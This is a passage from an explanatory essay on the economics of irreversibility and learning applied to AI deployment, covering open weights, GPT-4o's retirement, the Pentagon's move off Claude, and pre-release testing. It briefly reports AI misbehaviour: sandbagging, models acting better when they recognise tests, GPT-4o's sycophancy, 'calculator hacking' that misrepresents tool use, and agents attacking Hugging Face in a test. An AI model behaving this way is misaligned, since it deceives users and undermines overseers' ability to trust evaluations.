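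The condition that prudence exceed twice risk aversion is demanding. With the square-root function, prudence is three times risk aversion, and learning favours restraint. In one simulation, the prospect of better information cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if past use can't be reversed. With a logarithmic function, prudence is exactly twice risk aversion, and learning makes no difference unless use is irreversible. Many climate models use that function, which may explain why their builders found that learning hardly mattered. People more averse to risk than the logarithmic function implies should use more of the product today if they expect to learn. In the usual one-parameter measure, the dividing line is a relative risk aversion of 1, and published estimates run from 0.1 to 100.

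Risk-averse people may still restrict a harmful product severely, whether or not research is under way. The condition only determines whether the prospect of research is an additional reason to restrict it. For AI harms that accumulate gradually, expecting to know more in two years could be a reason for either a tighter or a looser limit today. Someone who wants a tight limit would do better to argue from the expected harm.

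Narain and colleagues think that the literature has made the irreversibility effect look more fragile than it is. They argue that Gollier and colleagues' condition is sufficient for the effect but not necessary, because it relies on Epstein's test, which is also only sufficient. They accept that the effect can fail for people who care much more about steady consumption from year to year than about the total. In their simulations, this preference causes the failure, not risk aversion by itself. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports the same exception. It does not apply to the planner in the running example, who adds up discounted benefits, but it might apply to a real society that would find a sudden withdrawal of AI services much more painful than a slow start.

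### The sunk costs of precaution

Precaution can also be hard to undo. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke cannot get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. A society that expects to learn more may want to pollute less now in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the investment is wasted. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) analyses this tension and finds that faster learning calls for lower emissions today if precaution has no sunk costs. If it has some, faster learning can call for either lower or higher emissions.

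Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculates how much sunk costs can matter. In the basic version of his model, a government can permanently cut emissions at an unrecoverable cost, while the social cost of pollution changes unpredictably. Under a conventional analysis, the government would adopt the policy once the social cost reached a certain level. Uncertainty multiplies that level by g / (g − 1), where g is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. If the discount rate is 4 per cent a year and the social cost has no trend but typically moves by 20 per cent a year, then g is 2, and the government should wait until the social cost is twice the conventional threshold.

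Greater uncertainty can also be a reason to act now rather than wait. Saphores and Carr model a pollutant whose environmental effects are uncertain and find that society should curb emissions immediately when the uncertainty is large enough. When it is small, they find no simple rule, because the two kinds of irreversibility have opposing effects.

How far these results apply to slowing AI depends on how much of the cost of a slowdown is sunk. Pindyck's policy is permanent and its entire cost is unrecoverable, whereas a delayed release is temporary. The benefits lost during the delay cannot be recovered either, but the running example already counts them as the 2 that the planner gives up. If setting up the delay also required spending on testing centres or legal compliance, waiting for certain research would still beat an irreversible deployment as long as that spending was below 3.4.

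### The option value of not legislating

Some opponents of AI regulation apply the argument for waiting to regulation rather than to deployment. In *The Value of Waiting*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold an option much like an investor's. They can act now or wait until they know more, and a hasty law uses up the option. Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI ungoverned in the United States, which already has consumer protection law, product recall powers and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

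The logic is the same as Arrow and Fisher's, with the law in place of the building project. It is sound if the law is harder to undo than what companies do without it. Suppose a rule would hold the technology back for one period, and without the rule companies would deploy at once. Suppose also that research is certain to reveal any harm by the second period. If nobody can lift the rule, the technology stays unused in both periods and is worth 0.

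| | Government can lift the rule | Nobody can lift the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment can be withdrawn | No rule: 9.2 against 7.2 | No rule: 9.2 against 0 |
| Deployment cannot be withdrawn | Rule: 7.2 against 3.8 | No rule: 3.8 against 0 |

Rinehart's conclusion holds in three of the four cases. His argument is stronger for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers and could withdraw at little cost, at least if withdrawing it would end the harm. The existing powers he lists mostly suit such products, because they let the authorities act after something has gone wrong.

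They do not suit the release of a model's parameters, which nobody can take back. Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, but detection helps only if someone can still act on what it reveals. A government that waits can still legislate later, but if a company releases the model in the meantime, the public loses the option of keeping it out of circulation. Fisher and Hanemann apply similar reasoning to pollution that may do permanent damage. They treat the failure to control it as the irreversible act, because a government that has been too strict can let the pollution resume.

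Treich recalls that scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals responsible, until 1987. He accepts that in 1974 the probability of catastrophe seemed low and that the costs of cutting emissions would surely have exceeded the expected benefits. But he objects that this calculation leaves out both the irreversibility of the damage and the prospect of learning more. He does not claim to know what policy a better analysis would have supported.

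Rinehart's strongest argument is that a temporary rule may become permanent. Legislatures can repeal laws but may never do so, and companies that have adapted to a rule may lobby to keep it. If r is the probability that the rule stays in force whatever the research shows, then holding the technology back is worth (1 − r) × 7.2. This exceeds the 3.8 from an irreversible deployment if r is below about 0.47. Under these assumptions, an opponent of the rule would have to believe that it had roughly an even chance of never being lifted. Less reliable research would lower that threshold, and an expiry date in the rule would lower r.

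## Which harms can be undone

In the running example, a planner who can withdraw a technology if it proves harmful should deploy it while research continues, and one who cannot should wait. Which case a real AI deployment resembles depends on whether the developer can withdraw the system, whether the people who depend on it will let that happen, and whether anyone can repair the damage it has already done. A company can switch off a chatbot within minutes, but angry customers may make it switch the chatbot back on, and switching it off does not help a user who has already acted on dangerous medical advice.

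The earlier calculation counted the loss from withdrawing a technology, but not the harm the technology does while it is being withdrawn. Suppose each period lasts a year, and a technology that research has shown to be harmful stays in full use for a fraction w of the second year. Deploying while doing research is then worth 9.2 − 5.4w, compared with 7.2 for waiting, so deployment is better only if withdrawal takes less than about four and a half months.

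Damage that continues after withdrawal has a similar effect. If a fraction f of the yearly damage continues through the second year, deploying is worth 9.2 − 7.2f, and waiting is better once f exceeds about 28 per cent. When f reaches 75 per cent, withdrawal is pointless, because the planner would give up a benefit of 10 to avoid damage of 10. Deploying is then worth 3.8, the same as if withdrawal were impossible.

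### The objection that every act is irreversible

Any act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) acknowledges in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis instead of working, for example, never gets the afternoon back. Some people therefore doubt the distinction between harms that can be undone and harms that can't. But Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two more specific ideas in mind.

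One idea of irreversible harm is the loss of the flexibility that option value measures. The tennis player loses little flexibility, because the player can still work tomorrow. The other idea is the loss of something unique, such as a species, which people do not value in the way they value money. Sunstein does not claim that unique things are infinitely valuable, and he does not derive a particular policy from their uniqueness. But their uniqueness is a problem for anyone who, like the planner in the running example, measures every benefit and harm on one scale.

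Neither idea makes irreversibility decisive. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but that doesn't justify a special policy for protecting wisdom teeth. Sunstein also doubts there is a clear line between reversible and irreversible harm, since people can restore even a lost forest with enough money and time.

### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) is the clearest example of an irreversible step in AI. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a private model later but cannot make a published one private again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

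Publishing a model's weights can help people discover harms. Outside researchers used the published weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, for independent safety research. But after publication, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, users can easily disable its safeguards, and nobody can fix a newly discovered problem in every copy.

How much the permanence of a release matters depends on what is already available. Bengio and colleagues describe assessing a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. Publishing a model weaker than several already in circulation is permanent but may add very little risk. Small additions can still accumulate over a series of releases.

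A developer can also run the model on its own servers first and decide later whether to publish it. If this brought the same benefits as publishing, the planner in the running example would get 9.2 instead of 3.8. It often brings fewer, because outsiders cannot freely study or adapt the model. Withholding the model also achieves less if a rival publishes a similar one anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, chosen according to demonstrated safety and the context of the release.

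### Models that people rely on

Developers have much more control over models on their own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Withdrawing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored the old model within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 per cent expressed dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts and all carried the campaign's hashtag, so they show why people protested but not how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

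Six months later, in February 2026, OpenAI again retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with about two weeks' notice, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026) describes supporters still campaigning in October. One of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model. By November, users were complaining about the loss of a much newer model, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026).

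The feature that makes a system harmful may also make people resist its withdrawal. OpenAI had said that one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself.

A company can usually undo the withdrawal of an AI model. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that companies almost never completely delete the models they retire. They can therefore withdraw a model they suspect is harmful and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong.

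Organisations may need longer than individuals to give up a model. In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's model Claude after a dispute over limits on its military use. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

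Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were stalling, while others had gone back to querying data by hand in Excel. Palantir, a software contractor, faced rebuilding parts of an intelligence and targeting system. The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

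With the running example's figures, a planner who expected a harmful technology to stay in full use for seven months after the harm was discovered should not deploy it during the research. If use instead fell steadily to zero over those seven months, deploying would be slightly better than waiting, at about 7.6 against 7.2. The Pentagon might also have moved faster if the reason had been evidence of serious harm. One federal agency planned to go slowly because it expected the government and Anthropic to settle their dispute.

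Both ChatGPT's users and the Pentagon could switch to another AI model. If the harm came from relying on AI at all, people would have to go back to working without it, which would probably be harder. Acemoglu and Lensman's model accounts for this with a probability that a whole sector cannot switch back.

### Damage that outlasts the system

People can partly repair harms that build up gradually, but repair becomes more expensive the longer they wait. If pupils taught by an AI tutor for two years turn out to write less well, their school district can drop the tutor and pay for extra lessons, but pupils who have already left will miss them. A firm whose staff have lost a skill can retrain them while it still employs someone who can teach it, but retraining becomes slower and more expensive once those people retire. A firm can also rehire workers it replaced with AI, but they won't get back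 the years they spent unemployed. Because these harms build up gradually, researchers may notice them early if someone checks how well people perform without AI.

Harm from biological misuse is much harder to undo. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the developer can shut the model down the same day and prevent further misuse, but the pathogen still exists, and any deaths it causes are permanent. Since the pathogen may spread from person to person, the damage could grow after the shutdown, and f in the earlier calculation could be greater than 1.

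If humans permanently lost control of an AI system, nobody could withdraw it, and research that later exposed the problem would come too late. People might also lose the power to make many other decisions, so keeping control has an unusually large option value. But slowing deployment would not prevent a loss of control during training or testing.

Sunstein treats the scale of such harms as a separate reason for caution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For possible catastrophes, he recommends special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for these precautions. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now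 and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The first two are good reasons to expect too little precaution in practice, but they do not justify extra precaution by a planner who has already counted the full expected damage. Only the third challenges that calculation, because expected damage cannot be calculated without probabilities.

### The release ladder

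Developers usually release AI in steps. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models two kinds of step. A patch, such as a small adjustment to a model or its price, costs little and is easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new underlying model, costs more and is harder to reverse. Between steps the company waits, which keeps both options open but delays the improvement.

In the model, a single number represents the product's technical condition and reputation. Only the company can see this number, which changes unpredictably. If it falls to a lower threshold, the company patches the product, and if it rises to an upper threshold, the company pivots. Either action moves the number to a target level. The company also decides how often to publish performance and safety results, and customers adopt the product once their estimate of its condition is high enough.

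Buhai's main result is that a company that announces short silences around the thresholds does best by acting exactly when it reaches one, never choosing at random between acting and waiting. The company then has long quiet spells with frequent patches and occasional pivots, which is how Buhai says AI companies behave.

Debt can lead a company's owners to mistime a step, but if the company defaults, its creditors can take over and pay to put the system right. Debt can therefore destroy no more value than the expected present cost of putting the system right after the step that is hardest to reverse. Suppose this would cost $10 million and the company has a one-in-five chance of defaulting in five years' time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, debt can destroy at most about $1.6 million of value. If new owners could make patches at no cost, and the company is in no danger of default while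 it relies on patches alone, debt does not affect the timing of patches.

Buhai recommends certifying that companies can roll back their systems, using tests such as how long a rollback takes. Certification would also help protect the public, since a quick rollback limits the harm from deploying while research continues. The rest of Buhai's model is less useful for protecting the public. It includes gains to the company and its customers but not harm to outsiders, and none of its levels covers publishing weights. It also implies that outsiders will hear least about safety just before a pivot, although Buhai would keep the silences short and limit their total length. He sets out ways to test the model against companies' published records but leaves the testing to later work.

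### The irreversible cost of delay

Holding a technology back can also do permanent harm. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) rejects the strongest form of that principle because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose an AI tool for detecting heart disease would save 100 lives a year, but a regulator delays it for a year of research. If the tool proves safe, it will save later patients, but the 100 deaths during the delay are as permanent as any that a faulty tool would cause.

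Supporters of a delay therefore have to compare the probability and size of the losses from deploying with those from delaying, rather than just show that deployment risks something irreversible. The running example already counts the lives lost during a delay in the benefit of 10 per period, so adding a penalty because those losses are permanent would be justified only if that figure undervalued the lives.

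A regulator can prevent further losses from a delay by ending it, but a developer cannot stop the harm from a dangerous model once it has been published. How much harm a delay does before it ends depends on the use. Going a year without a homework assistant is an inconvenience, while a year's delay to an effective medical tool may lead to deaths.

### Deployments that can run alongside research

Even if a system can be withdrawn, deploying it during research is worthwhile only if its expected benefits over that period outweigh its expected harm. Suppose the probability of harm in the running example were 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the research were certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful. Deploying a fully reversible technology during the research would then be worth 4.3, while waiting would be worth 6.3, because deployment brings an expected loss of 2 in the first period.

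For deployments that pass this test, the prospects for withdrawal and repair suggest the following answers.

| Deployment | Can it run alongside research? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot for everyday tasks on the developer's servers | Usually, if users have an acceptable alternative |
| AI built into a school or firm | Yes, while people can still do the work without it |
| Published weights of a model weaker than those already available | Usually, because the added risk is small |
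| Published weights with new and dangerous abilities | No, research should come first |
| Model on the developer's servers that could help make a pathogen | Only if tested safeguards already make such help very unlikely |
| System that might permanently escape human control | No, because nobody could act on the findings |

A school's or firm's ability to undo harm from AI can change over time. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could have its doctors read some of them unaided, to maintain their skill and let the hospital compare results. It could also practise working without the system for a day. These precautions are easiest to set up at the start, before people have built their work around the system. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI first tried to remove it.

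## Whether learning requires deployment

In the running example so far, research works equally well whether or not the technology is in use. A planner facing an irreversible release can therefore wait a year, give up 2, and still learn everything. But if people can discover the harm only by using the technology, a planner who waits learns nothing and faces the same choice next year with the same odds. Two economic models of AI adoption start from these opposite assumptions, which explain most of the difference between their conclusions about the pace of deployment.

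### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can go back, but others are locked in and suffer continuing damage. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since an AI system that writes better can also produce more convincing disinformation.

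In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns only as time passes. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming, just as a study that finds no harm would. The number of sectors using the technology has no effect on when a disaster strikes, so society learns as much by waiting as by adopting it. They make this assumption for simplicity, but they also think that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used.

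A sector should switch when a year's gain in output exceeds the loss it risks in that year. In the simplest version of the model, the condition is

N − O > µhη × (O/(ρ − g) + (m − 1)N/(ρ − G))

N and O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and old technologies, and they grow at rates G and g. The risk of being locked in this year is the product of the probability µ that a disaster is coming, the chance h that it strikes this year if it is coming, and the chance η that the sector can't switch back. The large brackets contain a locked-in sector's losses. It permanently gives up the old technology's output, and although it still receives the new technology's output, it suffers damage m times as large, a net loss of (m − 1)N a year. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate turns a growing yearly amount into its present value.

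In their numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming at all, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the arrival rate h is 5 per cent a year. Half of the sectors that have switched would be locked in, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

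Suppose 20 years have passed without a disaster. The probability that one is coming has fallen to about 8 per cent, and a sector that would produce 100 a year with the old technology would produce about 113 with the new one, so switching gains 13 a year. If the damage in that sector would only cancel out the new technology's output, the expected loss is about 11, and the sector should switch. If the damage would be five times the output, the expected loss is about 78, and the sector should wait.

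If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. The formula implies that the first sectors should switch earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, because the technology is soon much better than the old one. But from about year 22, fewer sectors should be using it than would be using the slower-improving technology. The main reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future.

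This result depends on the figures. The jump from 71 to 500 occurs because 3.8 per cent is so close to the discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. The case for going slowly also depends entirely on lock-in. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

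Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help society learn or might increase the risk. They suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile, but leave that possibility to later work.

### Learning through use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) assumes that only using a technology reveals whether it is harmful. His model has the same two periods, benefits and damage as the running example. The planner deploys the technology to a share x of users in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is also x, so deploying to everybody is certain to reveal the harm.

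If the planner can withdraw the technology, deploying to everybody is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b = 2 + 7.2 = 9.2

The planner in the running example would deploy even without the prospect of learning, but a more pessimistic one would not. At a probability of harm of 0.3, deploying a reversible technology during research was worth 4.3, and waiting for the findings was worth 6.3. If only use can reveal the harm, deploying is still worth 4.3, but waiting is worth nothing, because next year the planner will be just as pessimistic and will still not deploy. In general, deploying a reversible technology is worthwhile if

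µ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 19/49 ≈ 0.39

Without any learning, the limit would be 0.25.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, the users who have it in the first period keep it in the second, whatever the planner learns. Deploying to a share x, and then to everybody else if no harm appears, is worth

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is what the deployment would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning, which is zero at both extremes. If nobody uses the technology, there is no evidence, and if everybody uses it, there is nobody left to protect. The best share in between is

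x = (b − µd + δµ(d − b)) / (2δµ(d − b)) = 7.4/10.8 ≈ 0.69

Deploying to about 69 per cent of users is worth 4.3, compared with 3.8 for deploying to everyone at once and 1.8 for waiting one period. Gans's 2024 draft has misprints in this formula and in the limit for reversible deployment, but the versions given here follow from the payoffs stated in the draft.

Even a pessimist might deploy an irreversible technology to some users to learn about it. If the probability of harm is 0.27, deploying to about 45 per cent of users is best, with a value of 0.7 compared with 0 for never deploying. Partial deployment is better than never deploying only up to a probability of about 0.29. The draft's formula puts this limit at 0.33 because it omits that comparison.

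Gans summarises the cases in a table comparing a planner who can learn with one who can't. An optimist is someone who would deploy without learning more, which in the running example means anyone who puts the probability of harm below 0.25.

| | Deployment can be withdrawn | Deployment cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only in use | Faster | Optimist: slower. Pessimist: faster |
| Research can find harm without use | No change | Optimist: slower. Pessimist: no change |

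The entries describe how learning affects deployment in the first period. "Faster" may mean only that learning strengthens the case for a decision the planner would have made anyway, as it does for the optimist with a reversible technology. A pessimist may also be unable to learn enough without deploying widely. If the initial probability of harm is 0.3, a trial on fewer than 22 per cent of users would leave it above 0.25 even if no harm appeared. The planner would stop after the trial anyway, so the trial would only lose money.

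Under both models, restraint can be justified for an irreversible technology, but the amount of restraint differs greatly. The planner in the running example should deploy to nobody if laboratory research is certain to find the harm, and to more than two-thirds of users if only use can reveal it. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument states that learning through use leaves no reason to delay. His table supports that claim for technologies that can be withdrawn, but not for an optimist considering an irreversible one.

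### Partial deployment as an experiment

The 69 per cent figure depends on Gans's assumption that a harm's chance of coming to light equals the share of people using the technology. If an AI system gives bad answers to one question in a hundred, a few thousand users will be enough to reveal it. But the harm from an AI system that weakens a country's news media might come to light only after most people have stopped reading newspapers. The table shows what these differences would mean for the irreversible technology in the running example.

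| How the harm comes to light | Best share of users at first | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A trial on 5 per cent of users is certain to reveal it | 5 per cent | 7.0 |
| The laboratory finds half of harms, and use may reveal the rest as in Gans's model | 37 per cent | 4.9 |
| The chance of discovery equals the share of users | 69 per cent | 4.3 |
| It shows only when everybody uses the technology | Everybody | 3.8 |

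A small trial that reliably reveals the harm is worth almost as much as a perfect laboratory, which would give the planner 7.2. If the harm appears only at full scale, a small trial can't reveal it, and the planner has only the original odds to go by. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.2 then deploys to everybody, and one who puts it at 0.3 deploys to nobody. Anyone who argues for deployment as a way to learn therefore needs to explain how much use it would take to reveal the harm.

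In the newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is more cautious than simply speeding up adoption, and close to what Acemoglu and Lensman suggest. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build such an experiment into a two-stage system of regulation.

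A trial in one place can also teach people elsewhere. If one country lets schools use an AI tutor, another can wait and learn from the results. Gans points out that such benefits to others usually lead to too little experimentation, because each country would prefer that another take the risk.

### What OpenAI missed in April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update that made GPT-4o too flattering passed most of the company's checks before release. Developers train such models partly by rewarding the responses they want to see more often. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

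The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

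The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it fixed much of the problem by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case supports Gans because a few days of general use revealed a problem that the tests had missed. OpenAI also admits that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A laboratory is unlikely to test a use that nobody there has thought about.

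But the small trial was also real use, and its results were misleading. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Expanding the trial from thousands of users to millions would have measured their approval more precisely without correcting this problem. What people learn from deployment depends on what they measure, so "learning by doing" takes preparation.

The testers' doubts were also evidence that OpenAI had before the release. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was to overrule those doubts on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial. If he is right, OpenAI could have avoided the harm without learning anything more, had it let unexplained doubts hold up a release as a rule. It has since committed to blocking releases on such grounds.

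After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. The company could then check for a harm before release that had first come to light in use. For a series of similar AI systems, learning through deployment and learning in the laboratory are less separate than in the economic models, because deployment can improve later laboratory work.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

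Tests before release have several known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note that a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that would fail elsewhere, and that in some experiments models have performed worse in tests than they could (known as sandbagging). People also use models in so many ways that it is very hard to design tests for every possible failure.

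OpenAI researchers tried to reduce these weaknesses in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted how often the replacements showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations and compared the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series.

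When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92 per cent of comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 54 per cent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical estimate of frequency was off by a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 responses, the estimate might be 15 or about 7.

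Models were also much less likely to recognise the simulation as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled almost all the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of the simulated conversations, which was close to the rate for real ones. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

The improvement over a very simple forecast was less clear. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the assumption that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed substantially. A regulator would most want to know about those changes, but 11 categories for one model is a small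 sample.

The simulation badly underestimated one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. It predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which better engineering might remove. Calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they later found that a simulation would have exposed it before that model's release.

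OpenAI has also used the method to find problems in advance. Its researchers took 120,000 tasks that employees had given to coding agents based on GPT-5.4, reran them with GPT-5.5, and simulated the tools' responses. They found before GPT-5.5's release that it misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Testing the new model on live systems would have been more realistic, but it could have caused the damage the researchers wanted to predict.

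Even laboratory work carries some of that risk. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

These results weaken the claim that developers can learn about AI's behaviour only by releasing it. But the simulation uses conversations from the deployment of earlier models, so the results don't show that developers could do without deployment. Outsiders without access to such data can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but the average estimate was then off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An entirely new kind of AI product would have no past conversations to replay.

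### Which harms a laboratory can find

Whether Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption or Gans's fits AI better depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory learning works when a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials often do. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the product and to one another. For example, AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but might later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short laboratory study could detect the first effect and miss the second. With a different product, it could detect an early benefit and miss a later harm.

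Misbehaviour is easiest to find before release when it is frequent and visible in a single response, provided that somebody has defined it and the grader can recognise it. The simulations in the OpenAI research covered one response at a time, so they could reveal that a model flatters people more often than its predecessor, but not how months of flattery affect a person's judgement.

A small deployment may reveal no more about rare failures than laboratory tests do. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million conversations, simulated or real. A public launch would eventually reveal the failure, but only after it had happened. Researchers can instead construct situations that make such failures more likely, although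 they then have to work out how often those situations arise in practice.

Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities before it is deployed. To find out whether it can help novices make a pathogen, for example, they can measure how much it helps with the difficult steps and treat strong performance as a warning. The AI companies that could not rule out this danger in 2025 reached that conclusion before releasing their models. Researchers cannot easily predict how many people would try to misuse the ability, but they may not have to if the possible harm is large enough.

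Effects on employment, education and public debate fit Gans's assumption best, because they depend on how millions of people and organisations adapt and may take years to appear. Acemoglu and Lensman give secondary education as an example of a sector that may be unable to stop using AI even after it is clear that students learn less. If both are right, schools face an irreversible harm that only use can reveal. Gans's model then supports introducing AI in some schools first, which also lets researchers compare them with the rest.

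### The case for gradual release

Many developers release AI in small steps, partly to learn from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this "iterative deployment" and explains that the company initially withheld its early language model GPT-2 because it expected powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, and thought the best way to prepare was to treat even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, which would let people learn how to make each one safe by using the one before it. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and reveals forms of misuse that the developer had not imagined.

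The argument depends on whether the next system's failures resemble those of the current one. Simulations by Williams and colleagues offer some support for a resemblance. They predicted the behaviour of new models fairly well from conversations with old ones, so neither the models nor what people asked of them can have changed drastically. But all the models belonged to the same series, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in capabilities.

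A step can also be smaller than a public release. In July 2026, OpenAI described letting some staff use a new model that could work on its own for very long periods. While OpenAI monitored it, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This resembles the small trial in the table above, which reveals the harm while few people are exposed to it.

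The main objection is that people must not learn about some harms by experiencing them. Discovering a harm through use is valuable only because it lets people prevent further damage. In the running example, the discovery is worth 5.4 if the harm stops when the planner withdraws the technology, but nothing if more than three-quarters of the yearly damage would continue after withdrawal. If a model has helped someone release a contagious pathogen, people may find out too late to prevent much of the damage.

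Gradual release is also a poor way to learn about a model whose weights are published, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. The developer would learn more, at lower risk, by first offering the model to selected users on its own servers.

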